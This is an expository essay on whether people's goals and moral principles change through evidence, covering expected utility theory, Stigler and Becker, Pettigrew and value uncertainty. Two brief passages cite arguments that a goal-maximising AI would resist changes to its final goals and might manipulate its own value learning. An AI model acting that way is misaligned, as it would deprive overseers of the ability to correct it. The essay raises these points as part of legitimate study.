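# Whether human goals and moral principles change through evidence, and what that means for a constant utility function

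## Goals, beliefs and learning in expected utility theory

People's goals change over a lifetime, and societies' goals change over generations. For example, a man who has eaten fish for forty years might give it up on principle, and countries that once imprisoned debtors have stopped doing so. Some of these changes seem to come from learning about the world, while others seem to be changes in the people themselves. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart, and some of them doubt that there is a difference.

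The disagreement matters for expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory represents a decision-maker by how strongly they hold each belief and how much they value each possible outcome. New evidence changes the beliefs, but the theory has no rule by which evidence could change the values.

### Preference and utility

Expected utility theory starts from preferences. To prefer A to B is to judge A more desirable, or more worth choosing. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), although many economists have used the word only for patterns in the choices themselves. Rational preferences are usually taken to be complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high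 as A, then she ranks C at least as high as A). The classic argument for transitivity is that a person without it can lose money for nothing. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a little for each improvement, she can pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, which leaves her with the option she started with and less money.

A utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent values each possible outcome. A ranking alone can't determine this scale, because it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this problem by using choices between a certain outcome and a lottery. For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, whose odds are adjusted until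 she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, much as it is for temperature. Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent the same person's preferences equally well. A utility function is therefore "constant" if it stays the same apart from the choice of zero and unit.

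Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, at the same odds, into two options does not reverse their ranking. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, which is one reason to read the theory as a standard for choice rather than a description of how people choose.

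These conditions concern only how a person's wants and beliefs fit together. They don't specify what anyone ought to want, and they don't require utility to be selfish or to measure pleasure. A person can assign utility to the welfare of strangers, to keeping promises or to the condition of fish.

### Credence and expected utility

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain and, if her beliefs are coherent, 0.2 in no rain. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is:

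EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utilities of the two acts are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug. Expected utility theory assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to acts. If the man came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would fall sharply, but the utility of his sister's survival would still be 1.

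Leonard Savage made the same division in his 1954 version of the theory, which is the best known. He separated states of the world from outcomes. An agent has beliefs about the states, which she is uncertain about and cannot control, and desires about the outcomes, which are what she ultimately cares about.

For the division to work, the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a drink for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too coarse a description, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so its value would change with the forecast. The value of "I drink lemonade in hot weather" does not depend on the forecast. Similarly, a person's utility function may appear to have changed only because an outcome was described too coarsely.

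### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, which forum authors often call a "terminal value", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it believes it will lead to something else it wants. English blurs the difference by using "want" for both, as in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin".

Instrumental goals can come and go quickly. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket, and so wants to get into the car, and so wants the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The person immediately stops wanting the keys, the car and the trip, but still wants chocolate. In the formal theory, instrumental goals are not part of the utility function. They come from the agent's beliefs about what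 leads to what, so they change whenever those beliefs do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes two ways beliefs can alter a preference. The first involves beliefs about what an act brings about. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may drop the preference if she stops believing it. The second involves beliefs about background facts that the act does not change. How much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, which winning the trip does not affect.

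### An example: eating fish

A woman enjoys fish and also cares about suffering. She assigns a utility of 2 to a fish dinner that involves no suffering and 0 to going without fish. If fish can suffer, she subtracts 5 for the suffering behind the dinner, which gives it a utility of −3.

Let p be her credence that fish suffer. The expected utility of eating the fish is 2 × (1 − p) + (−3) × p, which simplifies to 2 − 5p. This is zero at p = 0.4, so by her own values she does better to eat the fish if p is below 0.4 and to leave it alone if p is above 0.4.

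She begins at p = 0.2, where eating scores 1, so she eats. Then she hears of an experiment on how fish respond to injury. Suppose she thinks a certain result has a probability of 0.8 if fish suffer and only 0.05 if they do not. Before she knows how the experiment came out, her credences in the four possible combinations are these:

| | The result appears | The result does not appear |
|---|---|---|
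| Fish suffer | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Fish do not suffer | 0.04 | 0.76 |

When the result appears, she updates on it by conditioning, the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. After learning E, her credence in X becomes her earlier credence in X given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. She first sets to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, which here is the whole right-hand column. That leaves 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.20. She then multiplies both by 5 so that they sum to 1 again. Multiplying both by the same factor preserves their ratio, so fish suffering is still four times as probable as the alternative, and her new credence that fish suffer is 0.8.

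| Credence that fish suffer | Expected utility of eating | Expected utility of abstaining | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Eats fish |
| 0.8 | −2 | 0 | Stops eating fish |

Her behaviour has changed, and so has the rule she would state if asked. "Do not eat fish" now sounds like one of her moral principles, though she had no such principle a month earlier. Yet the three utilities are still 2, −3 and 0, and her behaviour and stated rule changed only because p changed. Her case follows the Florida pattern, since her dinner has no effect on whether fish can suffer, but how bad the dinner is depends on whether they can.

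By her own scale, she also has reason to welcome the experiment. If she ignores it, she goes on eating fish, with an expected utility of 1. If she follows it, there is a 0.2 chance that the result appears, and she then abstains and scores 0. There is a 0.8 chance that it does not appear, and then her credence falls to 0.05 and eating scores 1.75. Her expected utility from following the experiment is therefore 1.4, so the information is worth 0.4 units to her in advance, even though it might lead her to give up a food she likes. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967 that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility and learns by conditioning. An agent with a fixed utility function can therefore be entirely open to evidence and revise her habits and stated principles as often as the evidence requires.

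### Are all changes of goal like this one?

Two other diners show why the answer is not obvious. One counts fish suffering as −1 instead of −5, so eating fish is worth 2 − p to him, which is positive at every credence. The same experiment changes his beliefs just as much, but he keeps eating fish. The other never hears of the experiment and stays at p = 0.2, but she comes to care more about suffering, which now counts as −15. Eating fish is then worth 2 − 0.2 × 15 = −1 to her. She gives it up and announces the same rule as the woman who read about the experiment, but she does so because her utility function changed.

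Someone who saw only the behaviour and heard only the rule could not tell the two women apart, and asking them might not help. Yudkowsky suspects that the human mind does not clearly distinguish the two cases, so "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same kind of moral belief. The first usually depends on a factual claim about crime, while the second may depend on nothing further.

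A theorist could also divide the outcomes so finely that a single constant utility function fitted the conduct of the woman who came to care more, both before and after the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general worry that if any set of preferences can pass as consistent under a suitable description of the options, the theory rules nothing out. One reply is to allow only descriptions that fit a person's attitudes as a whole without needless complexity, or only distinctions that a person could reasonably care about. Without such a limit, "her utility function never changed" is true of everyone and explains nothing. The claim is interesting only when the constant function gives a better account of the person than a changing one would.

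So the question is whether all apparent changes of goal are like that of the woman who read about the experiment. There are four main answers:

- Yes: only beliefs change, and what looks like a new goal is a new means to an old one, or an old final goal applied to new facts.
- Changing goals is itself a kind of learning, in which people who are unsure what is valuable (a condition called value uncertainty) find out more about it.
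- Some final goals change without any learning, through such things as ageing, habit, hormones or the influence of other people.
- People test principles by living under them, and keep or discard them according to how that goes.

Some critics of the standard picture would reject how the question is framed. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant argues that values and beliefs are not separate kinds of thing. The same participant argues against modeling values as fixed by default, because real agents keep meeting things that don't fit their existing concepts.

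The question matters for artificial intelligence because researchers often model advanced systems as maximisers of a fixed utility function. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (Bales) examines an argument that we should expect highly capable systems to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such an agent would routinely revise its instrumental goals in light of new information, but would have a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If human final goals do change, a system trained on a static reward function (a fixed rule for scoring outcomes) could go on pursuing what people used to want.

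## The view that only beliefs change and final goals stay fixed

The case for constant final goals begins with a point of logic from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that writers on morality move without explanation from describing how things are to claiming how things ought to be. An "ought" adds something that statements of fact do not contain, so it cannot follow from them alone. For example, "fish feel pain" does not imply that anyone ought to stop eating fish. That conclusion also requires a premise such as "it is wrong to cause pain for the sake of a meal", which no experiment on fish could establish.

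Hume held a related view, that reason alone never gives anyone a goal. Reason can remove a desire by showing that the thing desired is not what the person supposed, or that the chosen means will not work. Hume might want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. If someone convinced him that it does not, he would stop wanting the fruit but would still like good flavours.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives the usual argument that some desires must be final. Each instrumental desire depends on an earlier one, as when someone wants the car keys because they want chocolate. This chain cannot go back forever or in a circle, so at least one desire did not come from reasoning about means. New evidence can change the instrumental desires, but it has no obvious way to change the final one.

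These arguments don't fully support the view that final goals stay fixed. They concern what reasoning can do, so final goals could still change through illness, age or upbringing. The argument about chains shows that a person has some final desires at any given time, but those desires might differ at 20 and at 60. Hume's gap is also a weak objection to philosophers who think people can have evidence about what is valuable as well as about ordinary facts. A defender of constant goals therefore needs another reason to think that final goals don't change. The best-known attempt to give one came from economics.

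### Stigler and Becker on constant tastes

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) takes its title from the Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. Economists had usually understood this to mean that an explanation stops once it reaches a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker wrote instead that there is no arguing about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

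To defend this, they replaced the goods in the older theory's utility function with "commodities", which people produce for themselves out of goods, time, skill and knowledge. For example, a person combines a concert ticket with an evening and an ear for music to produce the enjoyment of music. Commodities have no market price, but each has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit.

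One of their main examples comes from the economist Alfred Marshall. By the law of diminishing marginal utility, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. Yet the more good music a man hears, the more of it he is likely to want. Marshall's explanation was that the law assumes no time for the man's tastes to alter, and that here they do alter. Stigler and Becker explained the same behaviour with tastes held constant:

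1. The person's utility depends on music appreciation, M, and on everything else, Z. The function U(M, Z) never changes.
2. He produces appreciation from listening time and from "music capital", which is his stock of training and experience. The more capital he has, the more appreciation he gets from an extra hour.
3. Past appreciation adds to the capital, as does education.
4. The shadow price of appreciation is therefore the value of an hour of his time, divided by the appreciation that an extra hour produces, minus the value of the listening time that today's practice will save him later.
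5. As his capital grows, an hour produces more appreciation, so the price tends to fall. He consumes more of it, as people do with other things that become cheaper.

Suppose an hour of his time is worth $20, leaving aside the future savings. As a novice, he gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs him $10. Ten years later, he gets 5 units from an hour, so each costs him $4. Suppose he listened for 5 hours a week as a novice, which gave him 10 units. If he now wants 40 units a week, he listens for 8 hours, and if he wants only 20, he listens for 4. He consumes more music appreciation than before in both cases, but his listening time rises only if his demand is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price.

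On this analysis, some of the time that young people spend on music is an investment. Older people have less incentive to invest because they have fewer years left to enjoy the return, so the habit should grow more strongly in youth than in old age. If education makes it easier to build up music capital, educated people should also listen to more of the music that educated people like.

For heroin, Stigler and Becker reversed the sign. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the user's capacity to produce it, so its shadow price rises with exposure. If one dose gives 10 units at first and 5 later, the price of euphoria has doubled, and the user might cut back from 10 units to 8. Those 8 units now take 1.6 doses, so his heroin use has grown by 60% while his euphoria has fallen, even though he likes euphoria no more than before. Heroin use grows in this way only if demand for euphoria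 is inelastic, so Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes the addiction, rather than the addiction causing inelastic demand.

Changes of belief explain little in these two examples, since the listener gains a skill and the heroin user loses a capacity. Beliefs matter more in Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, in which an advertisement leads a household to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give it more of something it already wanted. The strongest form of the view therefore holds final goals constant but lets skills and circumstances vary as well as beliefs.

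### Bradley's three models of preference change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examined the limits of this approach. Becker's thesis is that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and that this gives a general framework for explaining what they do. Bradley compared three models, each allowing more to change than the last.

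In the classical conditioning model, only the agent's information changes. Her fundamental desires and the credences she had before any evidence stay fixed. The woman who gave up fish after hearing of an experiment fits this model. The music listener fits too, if his information includes how much he now gets from an hour of listening. The model cannot explain a preference that changes when the agent has learned nothing.

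The Jeffrey conditioning model also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change. It takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose rule covers experiences that shift a credence without making anything certain. Suppose the woman only overhears a conversation about the experiment, and becomes 70% confident that the result appeared. Her credence that fish suffer would be 0.8 if she were sure of the result and 0.05 if she were sure it had not appeared. Jeffrey's rule keeps those two numbers and averages them by her new confidence:

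0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575

Her utilities are unchanged, but eating fish is now worth 2 − 5 × 0.575 = −0.875, so she stops, although she is not certain of any new fact. The model could also represent someone who thinks about fish for a long time and comes to find it more plausible that they have minds. It cannot represent the woman whose credence stayed at 0.2 while the weight she gave to suffering went from −5 to −15.

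Generalised conditioning can represent her, because it allows fundamental desires to change along with information and prior beliefs. But recording a move from −5 to −15 does not explain why it happened. In an earlier article, *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treated changes of preference as matters of judgement, in which a person makes up her mind, not as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, objected that Bradley's Bayesian model is unrealistic, leaves out an important mechanism of change and ignores relevant information, such as which options the person finds similar.

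A defender of constant goals can accept either classical or Jeffrey conditioning, since both hold fundamental desires fixed. Defenders of constant goals and supporters of the generalised model disagree about whether any real case needs that model. Because it is more flexible, it will fit every case the other two fit, so a good fit alone is no argument for it. Its supporters need cases in which the simpler models fail, or succeed only if we attribute beliefs to the person that they show no other sign of having.

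### Moral differences between societies

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that many changes in the morality of whole societies only look like such cases, and Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. Both belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive things as parts of a larger whole and not one by one. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* describes their position.

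Duncker's main example was lending at interest, which was the sin of usury in biblical times and is routine today. Loans in the ancient world generally went to people in desperate need, so charging interest meant profiting from their distress. In a capitalist economy, the borrower typically uses the loan to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to have a share. Duncker concluded that the meaning of lending had changed, while the way people valued each meaning had not. A single principle against exploiting the needy could have produced both the old ban and the modern acceptance.

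Asch argued that to show that two groups differ in their basic values, relativists must show that the groups give opposed evaluations of the same situation, understood in the same way. Showing that one group condemns what the other permits is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Boyd made the stronger claim in 1988 that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all of the moral disagreement that arises in ordinary life. Ragsdale (2021), in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience*, draws on Duncker and Asch to suggest that differences in values may be reconcilable because they rest on different understandings of the situation.

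Abortion shows that the idea can be hard to apply. Ragsdale offers it as a modern example of Duncker's point, because opponents of abortion generally believe that the foetus is a full human being and supporters generally deny it. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports that relativists cite the moral status of the foetus as a disagreement that factual beliefs do not explain. The relativists seem to have the stronger case here, because two people can agree about every stage of foetal development and still disagree about when a full human being is present. A belief about when that happens therefore already contains part of the moral judgement it is meant to explain.

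The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to find out whether factual beliefs account for moral differences. Ethnographies seldom recorded which factual beliefs lay behind a moral attitude, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, which he published in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and tied them to a string to play with. The play was rough, and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

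Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated treatment of animals that many white Americans would have found cruel. His informants did not believe that animals are unable to feel pain or, for instance, that animals are rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude". In terms of the fish example, they agreed about p but disagreed about how much suffering counts.

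The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against this conclusion. She argued that if every practice takes its meaning from the culture around it, an outsider can never be sure that the Hopi and the white Americans were judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would make evidence from fieldwork useless to both sides, since nobody could then show that moral differences come from factual ones either. It also considers her pessimism excessive, because careful interviews can reveal much about what people believe. It adds that white Americans in the North and South differ over violent responses to insults, though they seem to agree on what happened and on what counts as an insult.

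Brandt's result is good evidence but not decisive, because failing to find a factual difference does not prove that none existed. His study compared two groups at one time, so it bears most directly on Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are much the same in everyone. It also bears indirectly on change. All human societies descend from common ancestors, so if two of them now differ in their final values, those values must have changed at some point, either within people's lives or between generations.

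### Ice cream, a police officer and a novelist

The most careful test of the view as applied to individuals is in *Choosing for Changing Selves* by the philosopher Pettigrew (2018), who rejects it. He calls it the Unchanging Utility Solution because it would solve the problem of how to choose when one's values are going to change, by holding that they never really do.

Pettigrew thinks the solution works in some cases. In his example, he likes lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream on Monday, but by Friday he will like the chocolate more. If a friend offers on Monday to bring him one of the two on Friday, he should obviously ask for the chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only which flavour gives him more of it changes. Pettigrew compares this to exchange rates. If £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, a person who switches from wanting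 pounds to wanting dollars has wanted purchasing power all along.

The same reasoning explains what is wrong with an argument Pettigrew's brother once made. He hated broccoli and said he did not want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. But he disliked the taste it had for him then. If he had come to like broccoli, eating it would have given him the pleasure he had always wanted from food.

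In Pettigrew's harder case, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work. The conservation job suits those values fairly well, and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now.

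Pettigrew values the pleasure of eating throughout the week, but it is hard to name anything that Aneri values throughout in the same way. He suggests that the most natural candidate is "getting what she endorses". To work out how good a life would be, she would judge how far each moment gives her what she endorses at that moment, then combine the results, perhaps by adding them.

Under this rule, she should join the police. Suppose the conservation job would leave her values unchanged and be worth 60 a year to her. Police work would be worth 30 by her present values, but 61 by the values she would have after training. If we ignore the training period, the rule favors police work because 61 is more than 60, and it would do so even if police work were worth zero by her present values. Pettigrew objects that a person who would accept any change in her values, however large, for a small gain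 in satisfaction does not seem to value anything very much now.

The rule also has a strange result for Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will badly want to have written a book. She does not much care for the process of writing, and once the book is finished she will no longer care about having written it. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule gives her no reason to write. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to write the novel, since she would be working every day towards what she values most.

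One version of the solution escapes this objection. It adds up how much Chinara values her whole life at each moment, rather than how much she values each moment at the time. The years in which she longs to have written a book then count in favour of writing it. Pettigrew does not object to this version, which is a special case of his own theory. But it gives up the claim that her values are constant, because what she values changes from year to year and only the total she uses to make decisions stays the same.

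Pettigrew's objections concern how people should choose, while Stigler and Becker wanted to explain how people do choose. Aneri's values could therefore be constant even if "getting what she endorses" is a bad rule for choosing. A follower of Stigler and Becker might say that police training makes her better at working under orders, so she gets more of some lasting satisfaction from it, as a practised listener does from music. But while a person is unlikely to mind on Monday that he will prefer chocolate on Friday, Aneri might mind very much that she will come to care less about thinking for herself. If only her skills were going to change, it is not clear what she would be objecting to.

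### Can the view be refuted?

If one constant goal does not fit Aneri, a defender can propose a deeper one, such as peace of mind or a life that suits her. Since there is always another goal to try, it is hard to see what could count against the view. Callahan made this complaint about Stigler and Becker in a 2001 opinion piece for Mises Daily. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. In Callahan's view, Stigler and Becker had ruled out such changes by definition when they called them changes in "consumption capital".

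Stigler and Becker conceded much of this in advance, writing that their thesis does not allow direct proof and that anyone could list behaviour it could not yet explain. They called it "trivial" in one respect, because it only recommends applying standard economics as widely as possible. They asked readers to judge it by its results. Economists who can explain any behaviour by saying "tastes changed" have no reason to look further. If they assume that tastes are fixed, they have to find a change in prices, incomes, skills or information, and their explanation must be consistent with known regularities, such as the tendency of people to buy less of something when its price rises.

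The analysis of heroin partly supports this reply. With constant tastes, use of a drug that dulls the user's capacity for euphoria can grow with exposure only if demand is inelastic. The model would be wrong if researchers found that use of such a drug grew with exposure even though demand responded strongly to price. The model also implies that taxes will reduce addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, but their use of beneficially addictive goods a lot. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later extended the approach to peer pressure and habit by adding "social capital" to personal capital. The economist David Throsby, in a review, credited the book with "many testable propositions".

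These tests can refute only a particular model of heroin or music, though. If a model failed, an economist could describe the commodity differently and try again, and the general thesis would survive. The thesis is therefore more useful as a research policy than as a claim about what any one person wants. Stigler and Becker applied it only to behaviour that is widespread or persistent, so a single convert to vegetarianism would not count against it. Their success in explaining the demand for cigarettes would likewise be little evidence of whether the convert's final goals had changed.

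A constant goal can still help explain a particular case if it is specific enough to make predictions that could be wrong. "He wants the pleasure of eating" predicts that Pettigrew will order chocolate for Friday, and that he would switch to sorbet if he learned he would enjoy it more that day. "Aneri wants what she endorses" predicts nothing until someone specifies what she endorses in each year of her career, and then her changing endorsements explain her choices without the constant goal.

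## The view that changing goals means learning what is valuable

Aneri, who expects police training to make her value conformity more, might say that the training will teach her how much conformity matters rather than change her. New parents sometimes talk this way, saying that holding a baby for the first time taught them the importance of family. If they are right, people can be unsure or mistaken about what is valuable, and their goals sometimes change because they learn more about it.

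A Bayesian can represent this as value uncertainty. A person has several candidate utility functions and a credence in each. Her working utility for an outcome is its average utility across the candidates, weighted by her credences. When she learns something relevant, she updates the credences by conditioning, which changes her working utilities.

### Adaptive utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced this idea in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". They noted that people often don't know how much they will like something until they try it. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives the example of a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before she pays.

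Houlding calls the unknown quantity the shopper's "state of mind", written θ. Each value of θ stands for one complete set of preferences. The adaptive utility of a reward is then:

adaptive utility of r = the sum, over all θ, of P(θ) × u(r, given θ)

Houlding assumes that the shopper cannot choose the true value of θ and that it does not change. Only her opinion about it changes.

Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her. A banana is worth 8 if she turns out to like bananas and 1 if she doesn't, and she thinks these are equally likely. The adaptive utility of a banana is 4.5, so if she is buying only one lunch, she should choose the apple. But suppose she will buy ten lunches at this shop. Ten apples are worth 50. Starting with a banana is worth 80 if she likes it and sticks to bananas, and 46 if she dislikes it and goes back to apples. The average is 63, so she should try the banana, even though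 she expects to enjoy it slightly less than the apple today.

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane, whose work Houlding reviews, looked for this kind of behaviour in three years of American households' laundry detergent purchases. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they buy whatever seems best at the time.

The banana and detergent examples don't show that anyone's final goals change. Stigler and Becker could say that the shopper wanted a pleasant lunch all along and learned which fruit provides one. For the learning view to be a real alternative to constant goals, people must be able to learn about the things they want for their own sake.

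### The One True Utility Solution

Pettigrew describes a version of the view that meets this condition, though he ends up rejecting it. He calls it the One True Utility Solution. Its central assumption is that there is a single objectively correct utility function, though people may be unsure which function it is. A person's own, subjective utility for an outcome is what she expects its objective utility to be:

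subjective utility of an outcome = the sum, over all candidate functions, of P(the candidate is correct) × the candidate's utility for the outcome

On this view, desires follow from beliefs about what is valuable. The philosopher David Lewis challenged this idea with a theorem about Bayesian agents. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about particle physics. Defenders of the view, whom Pettigrew calls objectivists, would say that she used to be confident that a musician's life has high objective value and is now confident that it does not.

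Pettigrew describes Effie, a 20-year-old deciding whether to join the army. She thinks one of two utility functions is correct. Civilian life is worth 5 on both, but a soldier's life is worth 9 on the first and 1 on the second. Her credence in each is 0.5, so enlisting has an expected utility of 5 and she is indifferent. She has noticed that people come to feel strongly about the army during their twenties. She thinks she is equally likely to come to favor or oppose it, and that enlisting wouldn't affect which.

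| | Credence in the first function | Value of enlisting | Value of civilian life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to admire soldiering | 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to disapprove of it | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 |

It makes no difference to Effie's decision whether she uses her present values or the ones she will have at 30, because the average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, which is what enlisting is already worth to her.

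### A diner who is unsure whether suffering counts

The woman who gave up fish was sure that suffering counts, and only her credence that fish suffer changed. Suppose a friend has heard of the same experiment and also has a credence of 0.8 that fish suffer, but is not sure that animal suffering counts. Let q be the friend's credence that it does. She agrees that if it counts, a fish's suffering takes 5 off the value of the dinner. Eating fish is therefore worth 2 − 5 × 0.8 × q, or 2 − 4q, to her.

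She begins at q = 0.5, where eating fish scores 0 and she is indifferent. She is about to read a book arguing that animal suffering matters. She thinks she has a 0.75 chance of finding it convincing if animal suffering matters and a 0.25 chance if it doesn't, so she is as likely to find it convincing as not. If she does, conditioning raises q to 0.75 and eating fish scores −1. If she doesn't, q falls to 0.25 and eating fish scores 1. The average of the two later scores is 0, the same as her present score.

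She also has a reason to read the book. If it convinces her, she will abstain and score 0, and if it doesn't, she will eat fish and score 1. Her average score is 0.5 if she reads it and 0 if she doesn't. So Good's result about free evidence applies to learning about values as well as facts. However, Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI system learning new values may try to manipulate the process because of its current values.

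Now suppose instead that she is certain the book will leave her with q = 0.75, whether or not animal suffering counts. She may already have good reason to hold a credence of 0.75, in which case she should hold it now and stop eating fish today. Otherwise, the book will move her by something other than evidence, such as its author's charm, and the change in her values will not be learning.

### The reflection principle

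The general rule here is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires present credences to equal the average of the credences one expects to hold after learning more. For someone who is sure that she will learn by conditioning, the rule follows from probability theory:

1. Suppose she will learn which one of several findings, E1 to En, is true. Her present credence in any claim X must equal P(E1) × P(X given E1) + … + P(En) × P(X given En). This is the theorem of total probability, and it holds for all coherent credences.
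2. If she learns E1, conditioning makes P(X given E1) her new credence in X, and the same goes for the other findings.
3. Each term in the sum is therefore the probability of a future credence multiplied by that credence, so the sum is her average future credence.

The value of the fish dinner, 2 − 4q, changes in proportion to any change in q, so its average later value must also equal its present value.

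Cyert and DeGroot claimed that if someone will learn about her preferences after one decision and before the next, that prospect should change her first decision, even if the same information will arrive whatever she chooses. Houlding thinks this is a mistake. He argues that the average of her possible later opinions is her present opinion, so the first choice should stay the same. His reply works only if that choice leaves her later options open. For example, a person who expects to learn more about where she wants to live has a good reason not to sell her house yet.

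The second step of the derivation fails for anyone who will change their mind in some other way. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to become more confident of this now. Pettigrew treats Fernando's case the same way. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If this change will be irrational, he should ignore it and sign.

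Pettigrew's example of Franklin suggests that a foreseeable change of values can happen without a fault in either the person's present values or the later ones. Franklin prefers health charities to educational ones, knows that he will have the opposite preference when he retires, and thinks that both preferences are reasonable. Pettigrew compares him to someone whose evidence permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 in a stock market crash. If she drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything, and knew that she would, she does not seem irrational. The reflection principle still shows that the drift is not learning by conditioning, but that does not imply anything is wrong with it.

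For Pettigrew, how much Franklin should defer to his older self depends on how reliable he thinks his older self is, as it would with another person. He borrows an example from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people judge whether a claim is true. Nine will be right and one will be wrong, but nobody can predict which one. You judge that the claim is true, so you are 90% confident in it. Then you ask one of the others at random, who disagrees. If you are right, only one of the other nine disagrees with you, and if you are wrong, all nine do. The two possibilities now have equal weight (0.9 × 1/9 and 0.1 × 1), so your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed with you, it should have risen to 100%. You shouldn't simply adopt the other person's credence in either case.

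### Desire Reflection

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposed a similar rule for desires, which he called Desire Reflection. Something should be as desirable to a person now as she expects it to be, on average, later. The idea is that it is irrational to make a choice you can already tell you will regret.

Arntzenius imagines a customer who gets orange juice from a stand each morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee for the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch back. If she makes both trades, she gets the juice she would have had anyway and is 20 cents poorer. She might see this coming and refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable switches worrying. His own argument requires only a weaker rule, that conditioning on evidence should never by itself cause a violation of Desire Reflection.

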